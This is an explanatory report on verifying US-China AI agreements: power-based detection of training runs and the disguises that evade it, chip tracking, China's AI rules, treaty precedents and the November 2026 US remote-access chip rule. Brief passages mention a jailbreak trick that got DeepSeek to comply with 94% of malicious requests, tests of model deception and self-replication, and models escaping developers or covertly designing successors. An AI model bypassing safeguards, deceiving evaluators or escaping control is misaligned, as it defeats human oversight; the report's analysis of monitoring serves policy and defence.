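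The two governments could start agreeing on safety-testing methods without a treaty, and this would probably be easiest now, before China's tests become established. Chinese authorities have only recently started building a national safety benchmark for AI models, according to *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026).

But like the AI Act, a pre-release test would miss a model that its developer uses only in-house. Unlike a merchant ship, which has to enter a harbour to earn money, such a model never has to reach a foreign market. To cover it, the rule would have to apply before internal use, and a foreign government would need a way to learn that the model existed.

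## Whether compute monitoring could detect cheating

Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips, so monitoring chips could reveal a model that no pre-release test would cover. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a verifier has to check that a country uses its declared chips only as it says it does, and that it has no large stock of undeclared chips.

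No government yet has a dependable way to check what declared chips are doing or to find undeclared ones. The EU AI Act, for example, puts extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that it relies on figures developers report themselves. Researchers made real progress on checking declared chips during 2026. Finding undeclared chips remains much harder, especially in small numbers.

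### One declared data centre

Suppose China declares a data centre with 30,000 AI chips and says it is used only for inference, which means running finished models for customers. American inspectors would want to be sure that the site isn't also training a new model. Chinese inspectors would have the same task at a site in Texas.

The inspectors would first count the chips, check their serial numbers against the declaration, and install cameras to make sure that no chips left. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) says governments could start doing this at once, because it requires access to the building but no new technology. Chips could also confirm their location remotely by answering signals from servers at known places. Light can travel 300 km and back in two milliseconds, so a chip that answers within that time must be within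 300 km of the server. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen servers would be enough, at a cost of less than $1 million over several years. The method depends on keeping a secret key safe inside each chip.

Next, they would measure the power supply. In training, chips repeatedly process data and then update the model's parameters. Each update causes a brief dip in power that doesn't occur in inference. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a sensor around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 chip while it ran 17 AI models and 25 other workloads. Their software distinguished between training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even on models new to it.

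Gargiulo and Kulp then disguised training as inference in four ways and tested whether software prepared with three of the disguises could detect the remaining one. The software caught at least 99% of the training under three disguises and 48 to 88% under the fourth. An extra rule raised the detection rate for the fourth to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69%.

That approach requires examples of forbidden work. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) instead describes a monitor that uses a recording of a chip doing only permitted work and flags anything that looks different. It caught all 188 periods of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. The monitor depends on an accurate recording, though. With one faulty recording, it missed all 188 periods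 and gave no sign of a problem. Inspectors can test the monitor by running some known training. This test exposed the faulty recording, but it would not expose every kind of tampering.

Kimpson used one chip and a model with 168 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. If each of the 30,000 chips at the Chinese site had its own monitor with the same false-alarm rate, inspectors would get about 3,400 false alarms an hour. They would have to look for patterns across many chips, which should be possible because a large training run synchronizes thousands of chips.

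A meter for the whole building would avoid this problem. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested the idea on simulated data. With a meter that takes two readings a second, their method detected at least 96% of training runs that the operator had not tried to hide, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Only one of eight disguises worked against it. It hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a full day the method still detected at least 87% of the disguised runs.

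In small-scale training, the disguise also raised the compute needed for the same result by 93 to 267%. If that held for large models, a run that needs 29,000 chips for 100 days would need roughly 56,000 to 106,000 chips to finish in the same time. Buying and powering the extra chips would make the project easier to notice. But nobody has yet shown that the detection method works on a real data centre whose operator is trying to cheat.

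Power readings can also put an upper limit on how much hidden computing a site could have done, because every operation uses energy. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) treats it as an open question how tight that limit is when the operator is dishonest.

The inspectors would then compare the readings with the operator's records. For a declared training run, the operator would save copies of the model at intervals, along with a log of the data used. Inspectors could pick an interval at random, repeat the training from the copy saved at its start, and check that the result matched the next copy. For inference, they could re-run a sample of customers' requests.

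Inspectors would not need to check every record. If a share *p* of the records is false, *k* random checks will find at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. About 300 checks give a 95% chance of catching an operator who falsifies 1% of the records. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) calculates that if 0.1% are false, about 3,200 checks give a 96% chance.

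Re-running the calculations requires a computing centre that both sides trust, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". The American inspectors must be confident that its computers give correct results, and the Chinese operator must be confident that they won't leak its model. Repeated calculations can also differ slightly because of rounding, which makes a false record harder to distinguish from an accurate one. The Chinese company DeepSeek has published software that makes its model's results exactly repeatable, apparently with little loss of speed.

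With all this, the inspectors could compare the chip-hours available at the site with those accounted for in its records, which researchers call compute accounting. The site's 30,000 chips provide 21.6 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. Suppose the checked records account for 95% of them, and the inspectors can't tell whether the remaining 1.1 million are hidden work or measurement error. On the assumptions used earlier, a run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 69 million chip-hours, so hiding it in that gap would take more than five years. Hiding a run of 10^24 FLOP, the threshold for the ban in MIRI's draft treaty, would take less than three weeks. A 5% error would therefore be tolerable if the limit were 10^26 FLOP, but too large to enforce a limit of 10^24.

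Regular visits would still be necessary, to confirm that the sensors worked and that nobody had added chips or cables since the last count.

### Recording traffic without trusting the other side's hardware

Chinese operators will worry that monitoring equipment supplied by the Americans could be used to spy on them, and the Americans will worry that equipment supplied by the Chinese could report false data. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey that found no single technique can assure a government that a capable rival has not tampered with a chip's design or manufacture.

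One design avoids the need for a processor that both sides trust. The device would sit on the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world and compute a hash, or short fingerprint, of all the data that passed through. Anyone with the data can recompute the hash, but nobody can recover the data from the hash.

The foreign verifier would receive only hashes of the data. Later, it could pick a hash and require the operator to produce the matching data in a secure facility. Computers there would repeat the declared work and check that it gave the same result. Passive splitters, which divide the light in an optical fibre, would let each side watch the other's equipment without being able to interfere with it. Where the device needed random numbers, each side would commit to a number before either revealed its own, and the device would combine the two.

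Cankaya and colleagues estimated storage costs for a site with 100,000 chips. The operator would have to keep about 1,260 petabytes of data a year, and the verifier would have to keep 200 petabytes of hashes, under deliberately pessimistic assumptions. The operator's hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of the data centre.

No one is known to have built the device. Cankaya and colleagues simulated it in software, and the simulation handled about 39 megabits a second. A single cable at the edge of a data centre typically carries 100 gigabits a second, about 2,600 times as much. They point out that other systems already perform the separate tasks at full speed, and they expect a small demonstration to take a few engineers a few months. They add that security specialists still need to test and attack the design.

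A working version would make it hard to get the results of forbidden work out of the building, provided that inspectors could rule out every other connection, but it would not directly stop the work itself. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that some information could still leak. The design is promising for one part of the problem, but it is at a much earlier stage than the power sensors.

### Six layers

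A determined state might defeat any one of these methods, so Baker and colleagues propose combining six layers, each of which could in principle verify compliance by itself.

| Layer | What it adds | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Security features inside chips | Detailed logs of what each chip did, with potentially the smallest margin of error | Existing chips may be too insecure, and each side has to trust whoever made them |
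| Network taps | Data passing between chips, which inspectors can compare with the declared work | The strongest versions need new hardware around the chip |
| Power meters and other analogue sensors | A check that declared work accounts for all the compute used | They need a trusted place to re-run work, and some technical problems remain unsolved |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports of hidden sites or false declarations from people who know about them | They depend on how many people know and how loyal they are |
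| Staff interviews | Inconsistencies between different people's accounts | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Evidence gathered without the other country's consent | Governments may be unable to show it to anyone else |

Engineers could add some versions of network taps and analogue sensors to chips already in use. The last three layers need little new technology and could also help find undeclared chips.

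Several weak layers of monitoring can make a strong system if they fail independently. If each of six layers had a 50% chance of catching a violation, together they would have a 98% chance. In practice their failures would be related, because a government that had decided to cheat could weaken several layers at once by putting its most loyal staff on the project and controlling what the inspectors saw.

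Whistleblowing also works better against large projects. If 500 people know about a violation and each has a 0.5% chance of reporting it, there is a 92% chance that somebody will. With 50 people, the chance falls to 22%. Whistleblowing would probably be less effective in China than in the United States, because Chinese employees have more to fear from their government and fewer journalists to turn to. The United States might therefore want stronger technical checks on China than China would need on the United States.

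Baker and colleagues are optimistic about the whole system, but they say an operator could probably get around the three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. They found plausible answers to every problem they identified, though such answers are weaker evidence than equipment that has survived an attack by a foreign intelligence service.

### What works now

Ansari rated 20 ways of monitoring chips, verifying claims about them and enforcing limits. The table gives the main examples. Some methods appear twice because a basic version is more mature than one that could withstand a hostile state.

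| Readiness | Methods |
| --- | --- |
| Usable now | Physical inspection, rough power monitoring, cloud companies' billing records, recognising training when the operator cooperates |
| Needs engineering work | Chip registers, checking a chip's location by software, recognising training when the operator resists |
| Needs research | Meters inside chips that count operations, records that prove how a model was trained, secure processors attached to chips, remote off-switches |
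| Speculative | Chips that start a large training run only with several governments' approval |

The methods an international treaty would need most are therefore among the least mature. Ansari cites an estimate that security features built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. If a government ordered the work today, the features might be widespread enough between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

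Parts of this assessment are already out of date. In April, Ansari wrote that no published study had measured how often power monitoring would mistake other work for training. By late November, Kimpson and his colleagues had reported false-alarm rates for a single chip and a simulated data centre. Their results suggest that one of the more important gaps could close within a few years, though they don't move power monitoring into the top row for use against a hostile state.

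*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) is much more confident about declared chips. It rates each method by the facility size at which the method stops working, and it expects control of declared sites to work at any size. Its proposed regime would put every AI chip in a monitored facility and give inspectors continuous physical access. If inspectors still couldn't tell what some chips were doing, those chips would be switched off.

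Koopmanschap and Barten assume far more access than Ansari does. An inspector who can walk up to a rack and cut the power has little need for a tamper-proof meter inside each chip. Scher and Thiergart likewise argue that physical access can often substitute for technology that doesn't exist yet. If governments accepted inspections this intrusive, they could start monitoring declared chips soon. Otherwise, they may have to wait until the 2030s.

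Scher and Thiergart are hopeful about limiting how much data can pass between groups of chips. For example, 128 chips might have fast links to one another but only a slow link to the rest of the data centre. They could still serve text to customers but couldn't take part efficiently in a large training run. Ansari thinks imposing such limits with external equipment needs only engineering work, but he calls building them into chips speculative. He also reports doubts about how long either version would be useful, because developers are learning to train models over slower connections.

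### Chips that nobody has declared

Koopmanschap and Barten think finding hidden chips is the part of verification most likely to fail. Satellites can find large data centres, mostly by their cooling equipment. The table shows what they expect an observer to notice at sites of different sizes, measured in chips equivalent to Nvidia's H100. The last two columns show how long each site would take to complete a training run at the speeds assumed earlier.

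| Chips | Power | Visible signs | 10^24 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 | About 100 MW | Difficult to conceal | 7 hours | 1 month |
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Cooling plant unusually large for the building | 3 days | 9½ months |
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Cooling like that of a hospital or hotel | 1 month | 8 years |
| 100 | About 0.1 MW | Fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 9½ months | 79 years |

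One program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its test sample and missed all four below that size. The test was small, and intelligence agencies may do better, but smaller sites are easier to hide because there are so many of them. The world has an estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts.

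These results apply to sites that nobody has tried to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could not rule out a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although a site with close to 100,000 would be hard to conceal. A site of that size could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in a month.

The alternative is to count chips as they leave the factory and work out which are missing. Koopmanschap and Barten use figures from Epoch AI, which has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. About 1.1 million of the rest are known to be in China but have not been traced to particular companies. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work to trace many more, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for worldwide. Most of these chips are probably in ordinary use by small companies, but 10% of the chips left unaccounted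 for would fill the largest site in the table.

New chips would be much easier to track. Almost all of them come from TSMC, and only three companies make the fast memory they need, so inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a registered site. If that worked, a country could cheat only with chips it had hidden before the agreement began. Scher and Thiergart therefore prefer tracking chips to searching for secret buildings. Starting early also helps, because every month of untracked production adds to the chips that inspectors would later have to find.

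### Why compute limits weaken with time

Three trends would make any limit based on compute harder to enforce.

MIRI's draft treaty cites an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute a model needs by two-thirds a year. At that rate, a model that now needs 10,000 chips would need about 1,000 in just over two years. By Koopmanschap and Barten's figures, the project would go from mostly detectable to hard to distinguish from a hotel. Governments could keep lowering the limit, but they would have to monitor many more sites and could tolerate only much smaller errors.

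**Distributed training.** Developers used to need all their chips close together. According to Ansari, start-ups have trained models with up to ten billion parameters on computers spread across continents, over ordinary internet connections. Nobody knows whether frontier models can be trained competitively this way. If they can, inspectors would have to watch medium-sized sites that could not train a frontier model alone, and the satellite evidence would be less useful.

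Inspectors can track chips from the factory only if they know about every factory. China is building its own chip industry, partly to escape American controls. Experts disagree about how far behind it is. Some describe its manufacturing as generations behind, while others see its new designs as close to recent Western ones. A large chip factory is hard to hide, so China could not easily produce advanced chips in secret, but inspectors would need access to China's factories as well as TSMC's.

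In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) modelled an agreement under which two countries pause frontier AI development. As compute grows during the pause, a country that secretly restarts can reach the old frontier sooner, leaving the other less time to respond. In Gan's model, cooperation can last only while the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from the agreement. Restricting chip production would slow this loss of response time, though chipmakers would object.

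Even fast detection is not enough if governments respond too slowly. If inspectors detect a 100-day training run on day 20, their government has 80 days to establish the facts, confront the other side and decide what to do. For a hidden site with 100,000 chips, detection and response together would have to take less than a month.

### Revealing enough, but not too much

Inspectors need to see a great deal, and states rarely let them. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that this is because monitoring has to reveal enough about a state's weapons to show that it is complying, but not so much that it endangers the state. Sometimes no amount of monitoring meets both conditions, so the two sides keep arming even though both would prefer a limit.

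Coe and Vaynman found this problem in the Cold War, in great-power rivalry after the First World War, and in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq's fears had some basis. In 1999, American officials acknowledged that US spies had worked among the UN's weapons inspectors.

Inspecting AI carries a risk that inspecting missiles does not, because someone with access to a model's parameters could copy them. A register of data centres would also help a government planning to sabotage or bomb them, as Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to do. Even a power sensor carries some risk, since Gargiulo and Kulp note that researchers have used similar physical measurements to recover a model's design and parameters. Beijing is already suspicious of American plans to track chips.

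The danger depends on what a country declares, however. Foreign satellites can already find most data centres above 10 megawatts, so declaring one reveals little about its location. Declaring small sites would reveal more, because a rival can't find those by itself.

Engineers can also reduce what inspectors learn. Gargiulo and Kulp's sensor took ten million readings a second, but their detector worked nearly as well with only one in 256 of them. Kimpson and colleagues simulated a building-wide meter that took only two readings a second. Such a meter should reveal much less to a spy than a fast sensor on each chip, while still showing whether a large training run is under way. Hashes also limit what inspectors learn, though a verifier might guess a very short message by hashing likely ones. Cankaya and colleagues suggest preventing this by putting at least ten tokens in each message.

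New START, the US-Russian nuclear treaty that took effect in 2011, shows how governments can limit inspectors' access. Each country could carry out up to 18 inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed weapons and eight at other sites. Inspectors chose the site at short notice. They could count the warheads on a missile, but the host could cover them first to hide their design.

Over nine years, the two rivals let each other into some of their most secret military sites. They completed 328 inspections, about as many as their combined annual quotas allowed. The inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic, not because the method had failed, and the war in Ukraine then kept them from resuming. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, a year after the invasion, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

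A quota of 18 would work less well for data centres. Suppose a country has 100 declared sites and is cheating at one of them. Inspectors who visit 18 different sites at random in a year have an 18% chance of choosing it. If the forbidden training lasts 100 days, they make about five visits in that time, and the chance falls to around 5%. Later visits could still find a hidden missile, but they would find no trace of a finished calculation unless somebody had kept a record. Inspectors would therefore need continuous measurements between visits. The visits would mainly check that the measuring equipment gave true readings, and a quota might be enough for that.

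### What the present tools could support

The United States and China could already exchange lists of their largest data centres and confirm them by satellite. This would impose no limits, but each government would learn how well its intelligence matched the other's declaration before anything important depended on it. They could also begin registering new chips, although a useful register would take some engineering work and the cooperation of a few manufacturers.

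Existing tools could probably also verify a temporary halt at specified large sites. A switched-off data centre draws almost no power, so inspectors would not need to distinguish training from inference. But these sites earn money by serving customers, so a complete halt is much harder to agree on than a partial one. An agreement that let them keep serving customers would need the less mature methods for telling training from inference.

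A limit on the largest training runs, around 10^26 FLOP, might be feasible within a few years if inspectors could stay at declared sites. Errors of a few per cent would not matter much at that size. The main danger would be a hidden site with tens of thousands of chips, so each government would have to decide whether it trusted its spies to find one in time. Some uncertainty may be acceptable, because a treaty can deter cheating even if detection is not certain, provided the likely punishment is worse than the likely gain.

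Current tools could not support a limit of 10^24 FLOP for long. A hidden site with 1,000 chips could exceed it in a month, and normal measurement errors at one large declared site could conceal a violation. MIRI's draft treaty proposes moving even small clusters into monitored facilities, but that would help only with the chips that owners hand over.

Sharing the results of safety tests would be easier in some ways, since neither government would have to search for hidden chips. But each would need proof that the model its rival had tested was the one in use. Some chips can already run approved software on a protected model without showing it to either side. The largest models need several chips at once, and Ansari reported in April that the leading version of this technology did not yet work across more than one. Scher and Thiergart also doubt that existing chips could resist a hostile state.

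Compute monitoring cannot check some other promises at all. It cannot show whether a human approved a military operation or whether a model has escaped from its developer. It is also a poor way to verify an agreed slowdown in capabilities, because better methods can improve models without extra chips.

AI systems that do AI research may be the hardest case for monitoring. The sensors tested in 2026 distinguish training from inference, but an AI agent designing its own successor is mostly doing inference, so its power readings could look much like those of a model answering customers' questions. Reinforcement learning makes the two harder to tell apart, because a model in training spends much of its time attempting problems, which is also inference. To enforce something like Amodei's waiting period in China, inspectors would have to know what the models were working on, which developers on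 both sides would be most reluctant to show them.

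## What would bring China into an agreement and keep it there

Inspectors could monitor compute in China only if the Chinese government let them in and continued to do so. Its treatment of its own AI developers and its record on the treaties it has signed or refused are better evidence of whether it would than its public statements, since nearly every government says it favours cooperation. Its response to American chip export controls also matters, because they are its main complaint and the United States could use them as its main bargaining tool.

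### What Chinese developers must already do

Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register their model with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, before offering a chatbot to the Chinese public. The CAC had registered 346 such services by the end of March 2025. Another registry, opened in 2022, covers the algorithms that recommend videos, news and products.

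A 2024 technical standard sets out the assessment. The developer writes at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, puts at least 1,000 of them to the model, and needs acceptable answers to 90%. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions, and it may refuse no more than 5% of a set that it ought to answer. The second set includes questions about China's political system and history, so a developer can't pass by making the model refuse all political questions.

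The 31 risks start with threats to state power and "core socialist values" and go on to discrimination, theft of trade secrets, invasion of privacy and unreliable answers. None of them is about a model that helps someone make a pathogen or resists being switched off. Other binding rules deal with everyday harms too. Since September 2025, companies have had to put visible labels on AI-generated content and hidden labels in the file. Rules on AI that imitates human companionship took effect on 15 July 2026. A draft published in December 2025 would have made companies remind users every two hours that they were talking to a machine, and bring in a human if a user threatened suicide. Before the rules took effect, the South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable their humanlike custom agents.

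The Chinese government has written about catastrophic risks mostly in non-binding documents. In September 2025 its cybersecurity standards committee published version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, which added a guiding principle of preventing loss of control. The framework warns that models could spread knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and that flaws in an open model can pass to everything built on it. It proposes grading risks by how a system is used, how capable it is and how widely it has spread, but it sets no capability level at which a developer must stop.

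Company practice is similarly limited. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed safety commitments through an industry association in December 2024. A year later, METR counted twelve companies worldwide with published policies on frontier risks, and none was Chinese. The most serious published Chinese evaluation, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), comes from the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory. It tested Chinese and foreign models in seven areas, including help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, deception and self-replication. No model crossed its "red lines", but the laboratory could not rule out that most had reached the lower warning level for biological and chemical risks.

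The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported in September 2025 that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to bypass its safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models tested. An American agency has an interest in that result, but the DeepSeek model is openly available, so anyone can repeat the test.

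Beijing can make its developers wait for permission, as it did when it held back Baidu's chatbot for months. The CAC could add a test of whether a model gives help with pathogens to an assessment that companies already take. But its control over political content is weak evidence that it wants to. The 2023 rules also leave out models that a developer does not offer to the Chinese public, so, like the EU's AI Act, they would miss a model that a company used only in-house.

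### The ozone treaty

China has accepted and mostly kept costly limits at least once, under the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The best known are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam.

China at first stayed out of the Montreal Protocol, the treaty to protect the ozone layer. Rich countries had emitted most of the CFCs already in the air, while hundreds of millions of Chinese households still had no refrigerator. The treaty gave developing countries ten extra years to comply but few firm promises of help. In June 1990, its members agreed in London to create a fund, paid for by rich countries, to cover the extra cost of switching to other chemicals. The fund would have $160 million for three years, plus up to $80 million more if China and India joined. China joined in June 1991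 and India a year later.

China had reasons besides money to join the Montreal Protocol. Members had to stop buying CFCs, and later some products containing them, from non-members, so Chinese refrigerator makers risked losing export markets if China stayed out. Chemical companies were also developing substitutes, so China could still have refrigerators after giving up CFCs.

In 1999 the Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund agreed to pay China $150 million to close its CFC production, in yearly instalments that depended on checks of the closures. China stopped nearly all production in 2007, more than two years before the deadline.

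Some Chinese factories later cheated. In *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (2018), Montzka, Dutton and colleagues reported that annual emissions of CFC-11, one of the main CFCs, had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25%, after 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. In *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (2019), Rigby, Park and colleagues traced much of the rise to eastern China, using air samples from a South Korean and a Japanese island and models of how the wind had carried the gas. Emissions there rose from about 6,400 tonnes a year in 2008–2012 to about 13,400 in 2014–2017, mainly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei, which explained at least 40 to 60% of the global increase.

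The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had meanwhile found 18 Chinese companies that admitted using CFC-11 to make foam, largely because it was cheap. Chinese officials said the illegal production they had found was too small to explain the rise, but they inspected foam makers across the country and prosecuted offenders. By 2019, annual emissions from eastern China had fallen to about 5,000 tonnes, according to Park, Western and colleagues in *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China* (2021).

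Nothing suggests that Beijing ordered the cheating. It had signed a treaty it meant to keep and then failed to police its own factories. It could easily fail to police AI developers in the same way. A provincial government that had borrowed heavily to build a data centre might not check closely what its tenants were running.

China curbed the excess emissions only after foreigners had measured them without needing its permission, but a secret training run releases nothing that a station in South Korea can sample. The study that located the emissions also came about six years after they began, long enough for more than 20 consecutive training runs of 100 days each.

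A second gas makes self-reporting look even less reliable. HFC-23 is a powerful greenhouse gas that factories produce as waste when they make a common refrigerant. China and India reported that they had almost eliminated their emissions by 2017. *Increase in global emissions of HFC-23 despite near-total expected reductions* (Stanley, Say and colleagues, 2020) found record global emissions of about 15,900 tonnes in 2018, when the official reports implied about 2,400. China had no treaty duty to destroy the gas until 2021, so this failed promise did not breach the Protocol.

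### Weapons and hacking

China has behaved differently over nuclear weapons. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that China had about 600 warheads at the start of 2025, compared with roughly 3,700 in the American military stockpile and 4,300 in the Russian one. When the first Trump administration invited China to three-way talks in 2020, Fu Cong, then the foreign ministry's head of arms control, said that China would gladly take part once the United States reduced its arsenal to China's level.

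An agreed nuclear freeze would have kept China permanently behind. China also hides the size and location of its forces, partly because a small arsenal is easier to destroy in a first strike. Without a freeze, it has built more weapons. The Pentagon put the Chinese arsenal in the low 200s in 2020 and expects it to pass 1,000 warheads by 2030.

Chinese and American officials discussed nuclear arms control in November 2023, but Beijing suspended the talks the following July over American arms sales to Taiwan. An AI dialogue could also end over a dispute unrelated to AI.

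China does accept intrusive inspections where the rule is the same for everyone. It was an original member of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997, and international inspectors regularly visit its chemical plants. Every member must get rid of all its chemical weapons, so the treaty leaves no country behind. (The strongest powers also thought these weapons were of limited military use, which nobody says about AI.)

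The closest precedent for the AI understandings of 2026 is less encouraging. In September 2015, Xi and President Barack Obama agreed that neither government would hack companies to steal trade secrets for commercial gain, but the agreement included no way to verify compliance. The security company FireEye found that Chinese intrusions had fallen sharply by mid-2016, but the decline had begun a year before the agreement, while Xi was reorganising the army and the United States was indicting Chinese officers. By late 2018, a senior official at the US National Security Agency was publicly saying that China had violated the agreement.

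AI resembles CFCs in that it could harm the country that produces it, and China could give up the most dangerous versions and still have most of the benefits. But AI also brings military power, as nuclear weapons do, and China is behind the United States. Its models trail by only six to nine months, but it is further behind on compute. Beijing would want an agreement only if it looked more like the ozone treaty than a nuclear freeze, and much depends on what Washington does with its chip controls.

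### The chip rules after 16 November 2026

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and has changed which chips the restrictions cover several times. Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell its H200 to approved Chinese customers. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions in a rule published in January 2026. Officials consider each application separately, shipments to China may not exceed half of what American customers buy, and a laboratory in the United States must test the chips, which are subject to a 25% tariff on the way to China.

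Chinese companies could still rent better chips abroad. From about 2023, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips, and many of the new data centres there served customers in China, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released a rule against such rentals, and the rule took effect three days later. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes the rule's terms.

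| Route to advanced chips | American rule now |
| --- | --- |
| Buying Nvidia's best chips | The H200, a generation or more behind, is the most advanced chip that China can license |
| Renting a large cluster abroad | The supplier or data centre needs a licence, whatever country it is in |
| Buying through Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | A licence for every buyer, except companies based in the United States |
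| Having a foreign factory make a Chinese design | The designer generally needs American approval or authorisation |

The rule on renting applies to any company whose ultimate parent is in China, or in another country under an American arms embargo, once it has access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports a TechCrunch calculation that this equals the maximum computing power of about 750 H100 or H200 chips. At the speeds assumed earlier, 750 chips would need more than ten years for a training run of 10^26 FLOP but only about 39 days for one of 10^24. The limit therefore blocks frontier training but allows much smaller-scale work. The rule counts linked data centres together, but a Chinese company might still rent smaller clusters from several unconnected owners. This would help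 only if the company could train over slow connections.

Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days to get a licence. A data centre that starts doing so later needs permission then, even for chips it installed years ago. Systems that only recommend products or videos are exempt.

American lawyers doubt that BIS has the power to do all this. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the bureau used to advise that renting out computing capacity was not an export, and that it had asked Congress for a law giving it authority over remote access. BIS now says that the practice has been illegal since 2023. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the bureau's claims about earlier deals "contestable". A court could strike the rule down, and Washington would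 then have nothing to trade in this area. Chinese companies that relied on the old advice also have good reason to doubt future American assurances.

China's commerce ministry objected at once, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). It said the rule departed from what the two leaders had agreed and threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted. The trade truce between the two countries expires in January, The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* reported, so China will soon have a chance to act on the threat.

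### Why H200s are piling up in Hong Kong

In July an American official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of Nvidia's H200 chips had reached China (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). The Straits Times reported that Bessent blamed a "paucity of orders" in November and said the Chinese were trying to build their own chips.

The Chinese government is mostly responsible for the lack of demand for Nvidia's H200 chips. About 600,000 of them are sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing will not approve large-scale imports, according to sources in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Chinese companies want the chips badly. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost about $900,000 on the mainland's unofficial market, three times the price a year before. Several large internet companies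 have been allowed about 10,000 chips each. Financial Express reported that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips to Chinese customers in the quarter to 25 October, then stopped shipping them without explanation.

An H200 performs about as many operations per second as an H100, so Beijing is holding back computing power equal to roughly two-thirds of everything Huawei, the leading Chinese chip designer, will make this year, even though Chinese developers are short of chips. Eric Xu of Huawei gave the reason in remarks reported in ServerNews' *Глава Huawei*. He said that Chinese chips are slower but their supply is assured, and that China does not accept a future in which somebody abroad decides what it may buy.

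### Something to trade, or a reason to refuse

Supporters say the controls give Washington something China needs. China cannot replace foreign chips soon. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, which is less than 4% of the computing power Nvidia will ship. The Hudson Institute, a think tank that favours the controls, cites an even lower estimate from the Institute for Progress, of 1 to 2% of American output.

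The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, stacked memory chips that feed data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy. Huawei has relied on a stockpile of South Korean memory that Epoch AI expects it to use up this year. With Chinese memory alone, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028, and its chips should remain three to four years behind until at least 2030. Chinese laboratories still train their models largely on Nvidia hardware but use more Chinese chips to run them, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*.

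The controls could also make an agreement easier to verify, if they keep China reliant on foreign chips that inspectors can track from the factory. The November rule creates part of a register by requiring exporters who use the exception for American companies in the five Asian and Latin American countries to report each month what they shipped, how much, to whom and where.

Opponents answer that the controls give Beijing a reason to refuse an agreement. Xinhua quoted the foreign ministry calling the new rule "typical economic coercion". If Washington wants cooperation on frontier safety while it restricts frontier compute, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked in an Associated Press report, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

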